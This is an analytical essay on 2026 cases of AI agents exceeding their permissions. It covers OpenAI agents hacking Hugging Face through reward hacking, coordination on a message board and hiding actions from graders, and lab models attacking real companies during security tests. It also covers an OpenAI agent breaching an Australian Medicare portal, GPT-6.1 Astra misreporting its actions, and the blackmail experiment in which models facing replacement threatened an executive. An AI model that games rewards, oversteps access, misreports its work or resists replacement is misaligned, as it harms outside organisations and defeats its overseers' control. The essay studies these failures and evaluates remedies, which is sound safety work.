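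Some sources also claim that OpenAI ignored its own staff. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites media reports that people had warned the company that its approach to training could lead to incidents of this kind. Nguyen and colleagues write that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. The blogger thezvi recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and said publicly that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. These accounts make it more plausible that the missed alerts reflect a habit rather than bad luck, but they do not establish that anyone warned managers about this particular test before July.

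### The case from the agents' behaviour

OpenAI first regarded the intrusion as a security problem. It later concluded that models had resorted to "misaligned strategies" to solve hard tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. On this reading, the company's mistakes explain why nobody stopped the agents, but not why agents with a test to complete attacked another company. OpenAI says the attack consisted of actions "that no human directed" and attributes it to reward hacking, persistence, unauthorised communication and agents adopting one another's goals.

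OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to the research model and found that the reward hacking had grown during training, with agents probing their surroundings more and more often for ways to cheat. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high score. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page it was using had no way to set one, so the agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and earned its reward. Training rewarded each success, which made similar behaviour more likely.

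This is good evidence that the tendency existed before July, but weaker evidence of how much it contributed to the attack. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have" made the model more likely to use such methods. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to be able to run ablations on a model's training data. Until someone runs them for the research model, the link between its training and the attack remains a reasonable inference.

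The agents' persistence made matters worse. They rarely gave up on a task, and OpenAI let some of them reason far more than its products do. The more reasoning an agent did, the more likely it was to end up on the message board. Justin Cappos of New York University says in the university's *What Went Wrong* that a model will pursue its goal by any available means unless someone has trained it not to.

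OpenAI emphasises that the agents were trying to look up solutions, but METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents already had a way to produce the correct answer to any task. They kept going because a published paper about ExploitGym had led them to expect that the scoring program would also check how they got the answer. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the intrusion could not have improved their scores.

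A manager who read OpenAI's scoring code would have seen no reason for an agent to continue once it had the answer, which is discouraging for anyone trying to forecast what agents will do. The agents were acting on a mistaken belief about the test that they had picked up online and passed to one another, so better protection for the answers would not have removed their reason to attack.

The agents also got further together than any of them could have alone. One agent coordinated the others by sending out hundreds of assignments, which they divided and passed on. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would gather information for the group. However, the agents also duplicated work, got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause.

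The clearest example of an agent adopting another's goal comes from OpenAI. An agent preparing to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. No person had approved anything, and the agent that posted the message had no more authority than the first.

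METR and OpenAI describe the agents' attempts to hide their cheating somewhat differently. METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if they refer to different records. OpenAI adds that the agents tried to deceive automated graders almost exclusively, with little sign of trying to deceive human reviewers. This behaviour fits reward hacking better than a plan to escape human control.

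The phrase "no human directed" is accurate in the narrow sense that nobody told the agents to target Hugging Face. But people did tell them to break into software, trained them to keep trying, rewarded them for shortcuts and did not monitor their reasoning. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, thezvi described both misalignment and a colossal failure of supervision.

### The agents that refused

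Some agents read the message board and declined to take part. One noted in its reasoning that the others were hacking into infrastructure and concluded, "We should not." Another called the activity clearly unethical. One agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but raised an ethical concern about its own plan and invited objections. Another agent told it not to send the email. A few agents took destructive action to stop others from moving private data.

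Nobody has published a count of the refusals. Of the 1,200 agents on the board, 700 took part in the attack. The other 500 can't be assumed to have refused, because some may have finished their work before the attack began. METR found that by the afternoon of 11 July the vast majority of agents then using the board were taking part.

A few agents refused while others, under similar restrictions and able to see the same board, did not, so the setting alone did not determine the outcome. This was not a controlled comparison, since the agents differed in their tasks, in what they had already done and sometimes in the model they ran on. Still, the difference in behavior is hard to reconcile with the idea that the missing safeguards explain everything, or that the model had settled on a hostile aim. Training seems to have left these models with some tendency to respect other people's systems,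 but it did not hold in every run.

A tendency to refuse offers little protection when many agents run at once. If each agent independently had a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that 50 agents would all refuse would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. More than 50 agents had joined the board within hours of its first message. They were also not independent, because an agent that went ahead could supply the others with results, credentials and encouragement.

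The refusals could have been useful as warnings. An agent's statement that its peers are hacking a real company is clear evidence of an emergency, but OpenAI had no monitor reading these agents' reasoning at the time. The agents that interfered with data transfers had a better aim than those carrying out the intrusion, but they too took destructive action that nobody had authorised, so a deployer could not safely rely on them to police the others.

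### "Rogue", "misaligned" and "accidental"

Much of the public argument has been about which words should describe the intrusion. Nguyen and colleagues object to "rogue", "autonomous" and "misaligned" because they think these terms suggest a machine with its own intentions and distract from the people responsible. They complain that even official investigations of the case have used this language. Singh likewise argues that the phrase "going rogue" presents autonomy as the cause of the breach and hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that allowed it.

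Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* mentions several facts that might make the case seem less alarming, including the disabled guardrails and a possibly botched test environment, but concludes that people who play the incident down as anything other than "a misaligned AI going rogue" are missing the point. A member of the METR investigation, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get.

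Others avoid both extremes. Willison classes the case as one of several "accidental cyberattacks", a term that conveys seriousness without implying a motive. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously while it worked out what it could do. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in November by long-standing sceptics of technological catastrophe, sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. It adds that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

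The objection to "rogue" is sound if the word implies that the agents were no longer working on their assignments, since most were still trying to pass a test. The objection to "misaligned" is less convincing. Misalignment in the sense used here comes from training, and OpenAI trained the agents, so calling them misaligned means that the company made a product with a dangerous tendency and then tested it without adequate protection. The word excuses OpenAI only if people take it to describe what the machine wanted.

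Some people suspected OpenAI of seeking attention, and SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reported that OpenAI's announcement had divided opinion. OpenAI cannot have invented the breach, because Hugging Face discovered it first and reported it to the authorities before OpenAI said anything. But a story about dangerously capable models advertises their capability, and OpenAI may have chosen language that made its failure sound like a scientific milestone. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

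By 19 July agents had gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thought people were paying attention to the wrong part of the story, calls this takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure "probably the most alarming event in this whole episode" in CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, partly because no outsider has publicly assessed it. METR did not evaluate it because the period OpenAI had set for the investigation ended on 13 July. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of the investigation more frightening than its findings. METR says that its wish for companies to keep inviting outside researchers influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

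### Which changes would have prevented the harm

OpenAI would almost certainly have prevented the July intrusion if it had stopped ExploitGym on 27 June and kept it stopped until somebody had explained the message board. This required no new technology, and OpenAI's responders already knew that agents had gone well beyond their task, so the deployment view does not rely on hindsight here. The decision to restart on 7 July is harder to excuse, because by then OpenAI also knew that agents had seized control of a service on its network.

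A pause in late May might also have changed the model. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI found that training had rewarded agents for using improvised channels, and thinks this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to them later. If so, a decision about the setting in May affected the model's behaviour in July, and an investigator cannot attribute the harm wholly to either the setting or the model.

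Stronger isolation would have helped, but it is hard to say how much would have been enough. The agents exploited previously unknown weaknesses in the package service. OpenAI fixed those it discovered in early July, and agents found others almost immediately. It has since removed the service from that research environment. Doing so earlier would have closed the route the agents took, but tens of thousands of agents might have found another. *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents.

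Chain-of-thought monitoring looks promising. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, the company had improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so detecting the same incident is an easier test than detecting a new one. OpenAI's new rule for responding to alerts may matter more than the monitor, because an alert only helps if someone acts on it, and the staff who received one on 27 June let the run continue. The company now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

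Taking out the 198 unsolved tasks would have removed much of the pressure to cheat. The ExploitGym paper had said that some tasks might be impossible. But OpenAI wanted to find the limits of its models' ability, and a task that no model has solved may be the one that reveals a new skill. OpenAI could have kept these tasks and limited how long agents worked on them, or rewarded agents for reporting that they were stuck. Either change would probably have made an attack less likely, though agents with solvable tasks used the board too.

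OpenAI's product safeguards would probably have reduced the danger considerably, judging by tests the company ran afterwards. Some block hacking tasks altogether, which would have made the evaluation pointless. Others, such as instructions to stay within bounds or a second model that reviews risky actions, might not have interfered with it. OpenAI could have asked before July which safeguards it had to remove for the test.

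Of the remedies, different training would have the broadest effect, but there is the least evidence that it works. It would have had to cover more than a single experimental model, because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the intrusion, in the same week that OpenAI released it to the public. thezvi, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, argued that better safeguards will not be enough unless developers fix how they train models, and that nobody knows how to do that. OpenAI is now trying to teach its models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from other agents that lack the authority to give them. Such training could easily fail, since one agent recognised that it was about to do harm and still went ahead when another agent told it to.

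## Other cases of agents acting beyond their permission in 2026

After the Hugging Face intrusion, other developers searched their records and found more cases. Most came from security tests in which people had told an agent to attack an imaginary target and had mistakenly connected the agent to the internet. But an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government health portal had only a research task.

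Many of the tests were *capture the flag* exercises, in which an agent must break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. All of them involved Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that AI developers hire to test how well their models can hack.

| Agent | Task | What people had set up wrongly | What the agent did unasked | What would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
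| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Capture the flag | Open internet; the imaginary company shared its name with a real one | Attacked the real company in four runs and reached its customer-facing systems and data | A closed network, or a clear list of permitted targets |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Capture the flag | Open internet | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems | A closed network, or a monitor able to block actions |
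| Research model (Anthropic) | Capture the flag | Open internet; the intended target was unreachable | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | A closed network |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Capture the flag | Open internet; the model could not abort the task | Took administrator control of an outsider's system | A closed network, or a way to give up |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Security test | Open internet | Broke into another company's systems | A closed network |
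| Gemini (Google) | Retrieve information from an imaginary company | Open internet; a shared name | Entered the systems of three real companies | A closed network |
| Internal agent (OpenAI) | Research medical spending | Usual safeguards missing; a flaw in the government's portal | Went around blocks and read non-public files | A repaired portal, or perhaps live monitoring |

### Security tests with an open connection

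Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the review found three incidents among 141,006 runs. The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In August, while collecting records for METR, the company found a batch that its review had missed, containing a fourth incident from January.

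Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. Irregular said the fault was the same one Anthropic had described and involved no escape from a sandbox, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Google confirmed its May tests only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) adds that Irregular blamed human error for the overlap between the imaginary company's name and a real internet address.

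These cases favour the deployment view. People running a hacking test can foresee what an agent might do with an open connection, and they can check for one before they start. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Although the cases involve three developers, they are not fully independent, because one contractor's set-up connects them all. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said that tests have to become more complex as models improve, which leaves more room for such mistakes.

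The open connection explains how the agents could reach real companies, but not why some carried on after seeing evidence that the companies were real. Not every case involved an accidental connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test in which the model took unauthorised actions.

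### Agents that noticed their targets were real

Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, but it never stopped. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic later replayed parts of these runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and the model went ahead much less often. A sentence in the prompt about permitted targets might therefore have prevented much of the harm.

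Mythos 5 was less responsive to evidence that it was acting on the real internet. Early in its run it wrote that publishing its software there would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026. When outside computers began to install the software, it treated them as a scripted part of the simulation. In re-runs, stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

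The earlier context in the run seems to have distorted how the model interpreted that evidence. When Anthropic showed individual results from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5 without that context, the copies were much more likely to judge that the results came from a real system.

The research model stopped attacking once it worked out that its target was unrelated to the exercise. In July Anthropic treated this as grounds for cautious optimism, since the model was the newest of the three. But when Anthropic re-ran the model from the same starting points, the model usually kept attacking, so the earlier good outcome may have been luck.

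The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task after finding that it could not reach the target, according to OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026). It had no way to quit and went on to break into an outsider's system. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the session ended only when the model used up its text allowance. A harness that let the model give up might have prevented the break-in.

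Gemini stopped in all three of its runs after determining that the systems belonged to real companies, but it had already entered them. Google does not consider this misalignment. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google also saw no need to announce the incidents, because its safety checks had worked as intended. Three stops in three runs are encouraging, but a model that stopped only half the time would still have a one in eight chance of stopping in all three. Meta's first statement described the fault in the test and promised a full retrospective, but did not address whether Muse Spark had noticed anything.

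### Anthropic's change of mind

In July Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It withdrew that interpretation in September. Its longer assessment found two forms of misalignment in the models' behaviour: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. The company said it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

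The July account would have settled these cases in favour of the deployment view, but Anthropic now holds both that isolation would have prevented the incidents and that the models behaved badly once isolation had failed. The revised account offers little support for the threat view, because each agent worked alone on the exercise it was given and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or pursue any further goal.

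Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80 per cent of runs, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 per cent. The newer models took such actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the figures may be weak evidence of how they would treat real targets.

Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably catch this sort of behaviour. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, had complained a week earlier that outsiders could not check the company's assurances about its safeguards while it withheld the logs. In his letter, Casar (2026) also asked how often Anthropic's internal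 models had acted outside their authorised limits over the past year, and said the company had not answered this question. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 record and agreed to an investigation by METR.

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything. That may be true of Claude, but an OpenAI agent had already broken into a government system in June without being told to attack.

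### The Australian Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's universal health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, also ran a public portal where researchers could look up aggregate statistics. On 18 June, US time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

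Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that blocks were clearly telling the agent "no" and that it found a way around them. His deputy, Richard Marles, said it had chosen to "scale the fence". Both stressed that the harm was limited. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal was an old system separate from Medicare's own, and that the agent had reached public and non-public files but apparently no personal details.

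OpenAI's account is compatible with this. It said its models were trying to look up answers to questions about Australia and "took actions we did not intend". It told Services Australia by email that the agent had read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, deleted anything or kept any access. The breach happened while OpenAI was evaluating the model, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

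Marles said early on that the agent's visits to three other government sites, including the Institute's, appeared "entirely normal". But by the time OpenAI appeared before a parliamentary committee in October, it had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state sites, some of it non-public.

This case is harder to reconcile with the deployment view than the security tests are. The agent had internet access because its task required it, and no one had asked it to attack anything or told it that its surroundings were imaginary. A manager reading the assignment would have had little reason to expect a risk to a government server.

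A defender of the deployment view can still point to several human choices. The agent ran without the safeguards that OpenAI's public models have. OpenAI told the committee in October that it had added live monitoring that could raise an alarm, so it apparently had none at the time of the breach. Three weeks before the breach, one of its teams also noticed agents reaching the internet in ways the company had forbidden. However, that warning concerned OpenAI's own network barriers and gave little reason to expect a break-in during a search for health statistics.

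It is also hard to say which permission OpenAI should have withheld. A list of approved websites would not have helped, because any sensible list for research into Australian medical spending would include a Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI could not easily have limited the agent to reading either, since such a portal works by answering users' queries. The assignment would have passed a filter that rejects requests for hacking, so the filter would have had to catch the change in the agent's behaviour partway through. Once the agent had the access it needed, safety depended on live supervision, the portal's defences and whether the agent would stop when refused.

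OpenAI did not control the portal's defences. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. Narayanan and Kapoor's policy of resilience also favours stronger defences, but it makes organisations that never chose to use the agent pay part of the cost.

### The late warning and the parliamentary inquiry

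OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing past training and evaluation runs. It told Services Australia on 10 September by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency looked at the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The flaw had therefore stayed open to anyone for at least 34 days after OpenAI documented that an agent could exploit it.

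Kwon apologised on 6 October to the joint select committee on AI, which is examining the breaches and AI's wider effects on Australia. He said OpenAI had wanted to learn more before contacting anyone, and now accepted that it should give notice even with partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Albanese has asked investigators to find out why the government's own systems missed it.

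OpenAI told the committee that an alarm now sounds if a model in training uses the internet in a way it should not. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon said the alarm let the company warn the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. That is far shorter than 84 days, but the alarm did not prevent the hack.

The committee's hearings were due to run until 9 October. On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and messages about the breach after a senator asked for them. They show that the agency first rated the incident's impact "low" and that the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after OpenAI's email. The government has set up a taskforce and has been considering whether the breach violated Australian law and whether to require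 companies to report such incidents. OpenAI says it would welcome a reporting rule. The breach has strengthened the case for AI safety legislation that the government may introduce in 2027.

### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for reporting its actions to users. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it showed more of what OpenAI calls deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

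Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also improved by becoming less likely to stop before finishing a task. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. The Medicare portal illustrates the difficulty. A web page that fails to load and a server that refuses access both block an agent, but users want it to try another route in the first case and stop in the second. Training that rewards persistence therefore also has to teach the difference.

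Withholding a model is a clear example of controlling deployment. But OpenAI could make that decision only because it had measured how the model behaved, and it plans to find out what made the model worse and keep refining it. Unlike in the GPT-4o case, the company had tests for the fault that mattered and acted on the results, as the predictability view recommends.

Cancelling a release protects customers and the people their agents might affect. It would not have protected Services Australia, because the agent that entered the portal was internal. After a separate incident in September, in which an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions, OpenAI took the broader step of pausing training, evaluation and other use of its most capable models wherever tools were involved. Such a pause covers the setting in which most of the year's known break-ins occurred, but it also halts much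 of the company's research.

### How many runs went without incident

Case reports describe the runs that went wrong and say little about the rest. Anthropic's July figures look like an exception. Six runs out of 141,006 led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. But most of the other runs may never have brought the model near a real target, and a model deserves no credit for leaving alone a company it never came across. The more informative rate is

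break-ins / runs in which the agent could have broken into a real system

The rate would be 10 per cent if there were 60 such runs and 0.01 per cent if there were 60,000. Casar asked Anthropic which models, tests and dates the 141,006 runs covered. Without those details, nobody outside the company can tell which figure is closer to the true rate.

Anthropic later searched about 481 million records from many kinds of work and found no other case as serious as the four it had disclosed. This is good evidence that such cases are rare across its records, but the finding does not cover milder ones. Anthropic also used Claude to review the 9.2 million records that a first scan flagged, and Claude could have made the same error as the monitor that accepted Mythos 5's claim about a simulation.

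The number of known cases also depends on how hard companies look. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, and says it is spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for more. The total could keep growing even if its agents now behave better. Developers could learn more from the same records by counting how many agents accepted a refusal like the one at the Medicare portal.

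## Experiments that vary the model or the setting

Experimenters can separate the influence of a model from that of its setting by running one model in two settings, or two models in one setting, and counting how often something harmful happens. If r(m, c) is the share of runs in which model m misbehaves in setting c, the effect of changing the setting is

r(m, c₁) / r(m, c₂)

and the effect of changing the model is

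r(m₁, c) / r(m₂, c)

Either ratio is informative only if nothing else important changed and there were enough runs to account for identical runs turning out differently. If the deployment view is right, changing the setting should have large effects, and almost any model should behave tolerably in a careful setting. Models should differ in ways a deployer could not have guessed from the setting alone if the predictability view is right.

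### One model in different settings

After the July intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while attempting ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation that the agents behind the intrusion had been taking. OpenAI found that this tendency can drop more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt instead of the short, general-purpose system prompts that OpenAI normally gives its research models.

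The figure comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its laboratory was. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls the experiments preliminary and credits ChatGPT's harness in one passage and Codex's in another. "Can drop" also allows for smaller effects under other conditions. Even so, an effect close to this size would strongly support the deployment view, because nobody had to retrain the model to get it.

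If the rate of compromise is high, it may still be too high after a 100-fold drop. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all agents compromised outside systems under the general-purpose prompt. A 100-fold drop would reduce that share to 0.5 per cent. Among 1,200 agents, about as many as used the message board in July, the number of offenders would fall from 600 to 6. Those six could still pass stolen credentials to the others, as agents did in July.

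The harness and the prompt changed together, so it is unclear which of them restrained the model. This matters to anyone who wants to copy the protection, since a few sentences of instructions are much easier to copy than a whole harness.

*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the discussion site LessWrong, objects to OpenAI's claim that such measures reduce misalignment, arguing that they only treat its symptoms. The objection is fair for the model itself, because its weights are the same under both prompts. A customer who always uses the production settings may not care about the difference. But when OpenAI's researchers removed those settings, whatever tendency training had left in the model was still there.

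OpenAI also tested its auto-review system, in which a second model checks an agent's riskier actions before they run, on records of the July runs. It found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. This is weaker evidence than a fresh run would give, because a live agent might try another route after the reviewer blocked the first.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied the effects of individual features of a setting. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues measured how 12 such features affect models' unsanctioned behaviour. Among the most influential were the goal in the instructions, conflicts between goals, and whether the instructions told the model to act independently. Whether the instructions discouraged actions that people would not approve of also had a considerable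 effect. Deployers set most of these features themselves and can change them without the developer's help.

*Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), an older experiment, showed that instructions have limits. Anthropic gave each model control of an imaginary company's email account. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model with another system and that he was having an affair. The researchers counted how often the model threatened to expose him. They varied whether the model faced replacement and whether its assigned goal conflicted with the company's plans. In a related scenario, models could leak confidential documents to a competitor, but none did when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a goal conflict.

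When Anthropic then added explicit instructions not to do such things, blackmail became much less common but did not stop. DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a law firm's commentary on the study, explains that training on human ratings instils a strong statistical preference for good behaviour, which an assigned goal and a suggestive context can outweigh. This is plausible, but the experiment measured the models' behaviour and could not establish the mechanism behind it.

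Anthropic also sorted the completed runs by what the model had written about whether the scene was real. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was in a test. Because the researchers did not assign these beliefs, the two groups of runs may differ in other ways, so the gap alone does not show that tests make models look safer than they are.

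A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. During its 2026 break-in, Mythos 5 treated its belief that it was in a simulation as a reason to continue. Evaluators therefore cannot correct for such suspicions by assuming that they always shift results in the same direction.

The same model behaviour can also be more harmful in one setting than in another. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from three leading models to common questions about health and money. A fourth model rated the safety of each answer on a scale from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for users with particular circumstances. For highly vulnerable users, such as people with compounding problems of debt, illness or isolation, the ratings of the same answers fell from 5 (safe) to 3 (somewhat unsafe).

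Kempermann and colleagues tested whether it would help if users supplied the missing facts. They added up to five personal details to the questions, chosen either because users would probably mention them or because professionals thought them relevant to safety. The models' new answers did not fully close the gap. The study was exploratory, and nobody had checked the rating model against human experts on a large scale, so the exact scores deserve little weight. Still, its design isolates what Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind when they say that safety is not a property of the model.

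### Different models in the same setting

Rates of blackmail also differed widely between the 16 models, from several developers, that Anthropic tested in the blackmail scene. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. The rates for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were only 9 and 1 per cent, but these are not strictly comparable with the others because Anthropic gave the two models a simplified scene after they had often misunderstood the original.

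Newer models have done better on this kind of test. Anthropic reported almost no such behaviour in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). However, the model often recognised that it was being tested, and some of the bad behaviour returned when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition. Developers also know about the blackmail scenario and can train against it, so a good result on it is weak evidence of how a model will behave in other scenarios. Anthropic's 2026 models later attacked real companies during security tests.

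In a more recent comparison, published in September 2026, AISI put three OpenAI models through a simulated security test. The models could not reach live systems, and the filters that normally block hacking were switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a *supply-chain attack*, which corrupts software that other people rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The targeted software was outside the scope of the test.

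Whether the gap could easily be due to chance depends on the number of runs. The two percentages are consistent with 14 attacks in 48 runs for Astra and 3 in 48 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference that chance would rarely produce. They are also consistent with 7 in 24 for Astra and 1 in 16 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which could happen by chance fairly easily.

Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness. In a later test of skill alone, AISI asked models to take over a well-defended imitation of a company's network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore have completed fewer attacks in September partly because it was less skilled. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since AISI found that Astra also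 engaged more often in unsanctioned activities short of a complete attack. Greater skill and greater willingness both give a deployer reason to worry, but a developer needs to know which is responsible, because training a model to respect its limits would not address a rise in skill.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of its predecessors ever did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of these attacks. But an operator who saw only the requests might have wrongly concluded that the model would wait for a real answer.

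AISI also changed the setting by rewriting the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. AISI regards the model's awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its results, because Astra might behave differently towards systems it believed were real.

In July AISI had obtained another comparison by accident, during 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models on two simulated networks. It had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and switched off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, over nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

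| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

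The difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would be unlikely to arise by chance if the runs were independent, but they were not. A single agent took most of the unsanctioned actions in one sustained effort, and it left accounts and files on the internet that later agents found and used. The nine runs with unsanctioned actions may therefore be closer to one event and its consequences than to nine separate failures.

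The setting also varied slightly between runs. A fault in some prompts led agents to believe they could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. This does not fully explain what happened, because some agents that had all the instructions they needed also misbehaved. OpenAI adds that the prompt named the networks that agents could attack and some systems that were off limits, but did not tell them how they could use the internet. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. The people who designed this setting had relied on an incorrect forecast of how the models would behave.

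Commercial models differ in size, data and training, so comparing them cannot identify what makes one worse than another. Researchers can get closer by using training to change one thing about a copy of a model, then comparing the copy with the original. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without mentioning them, then asked it questions unrelated to programming.

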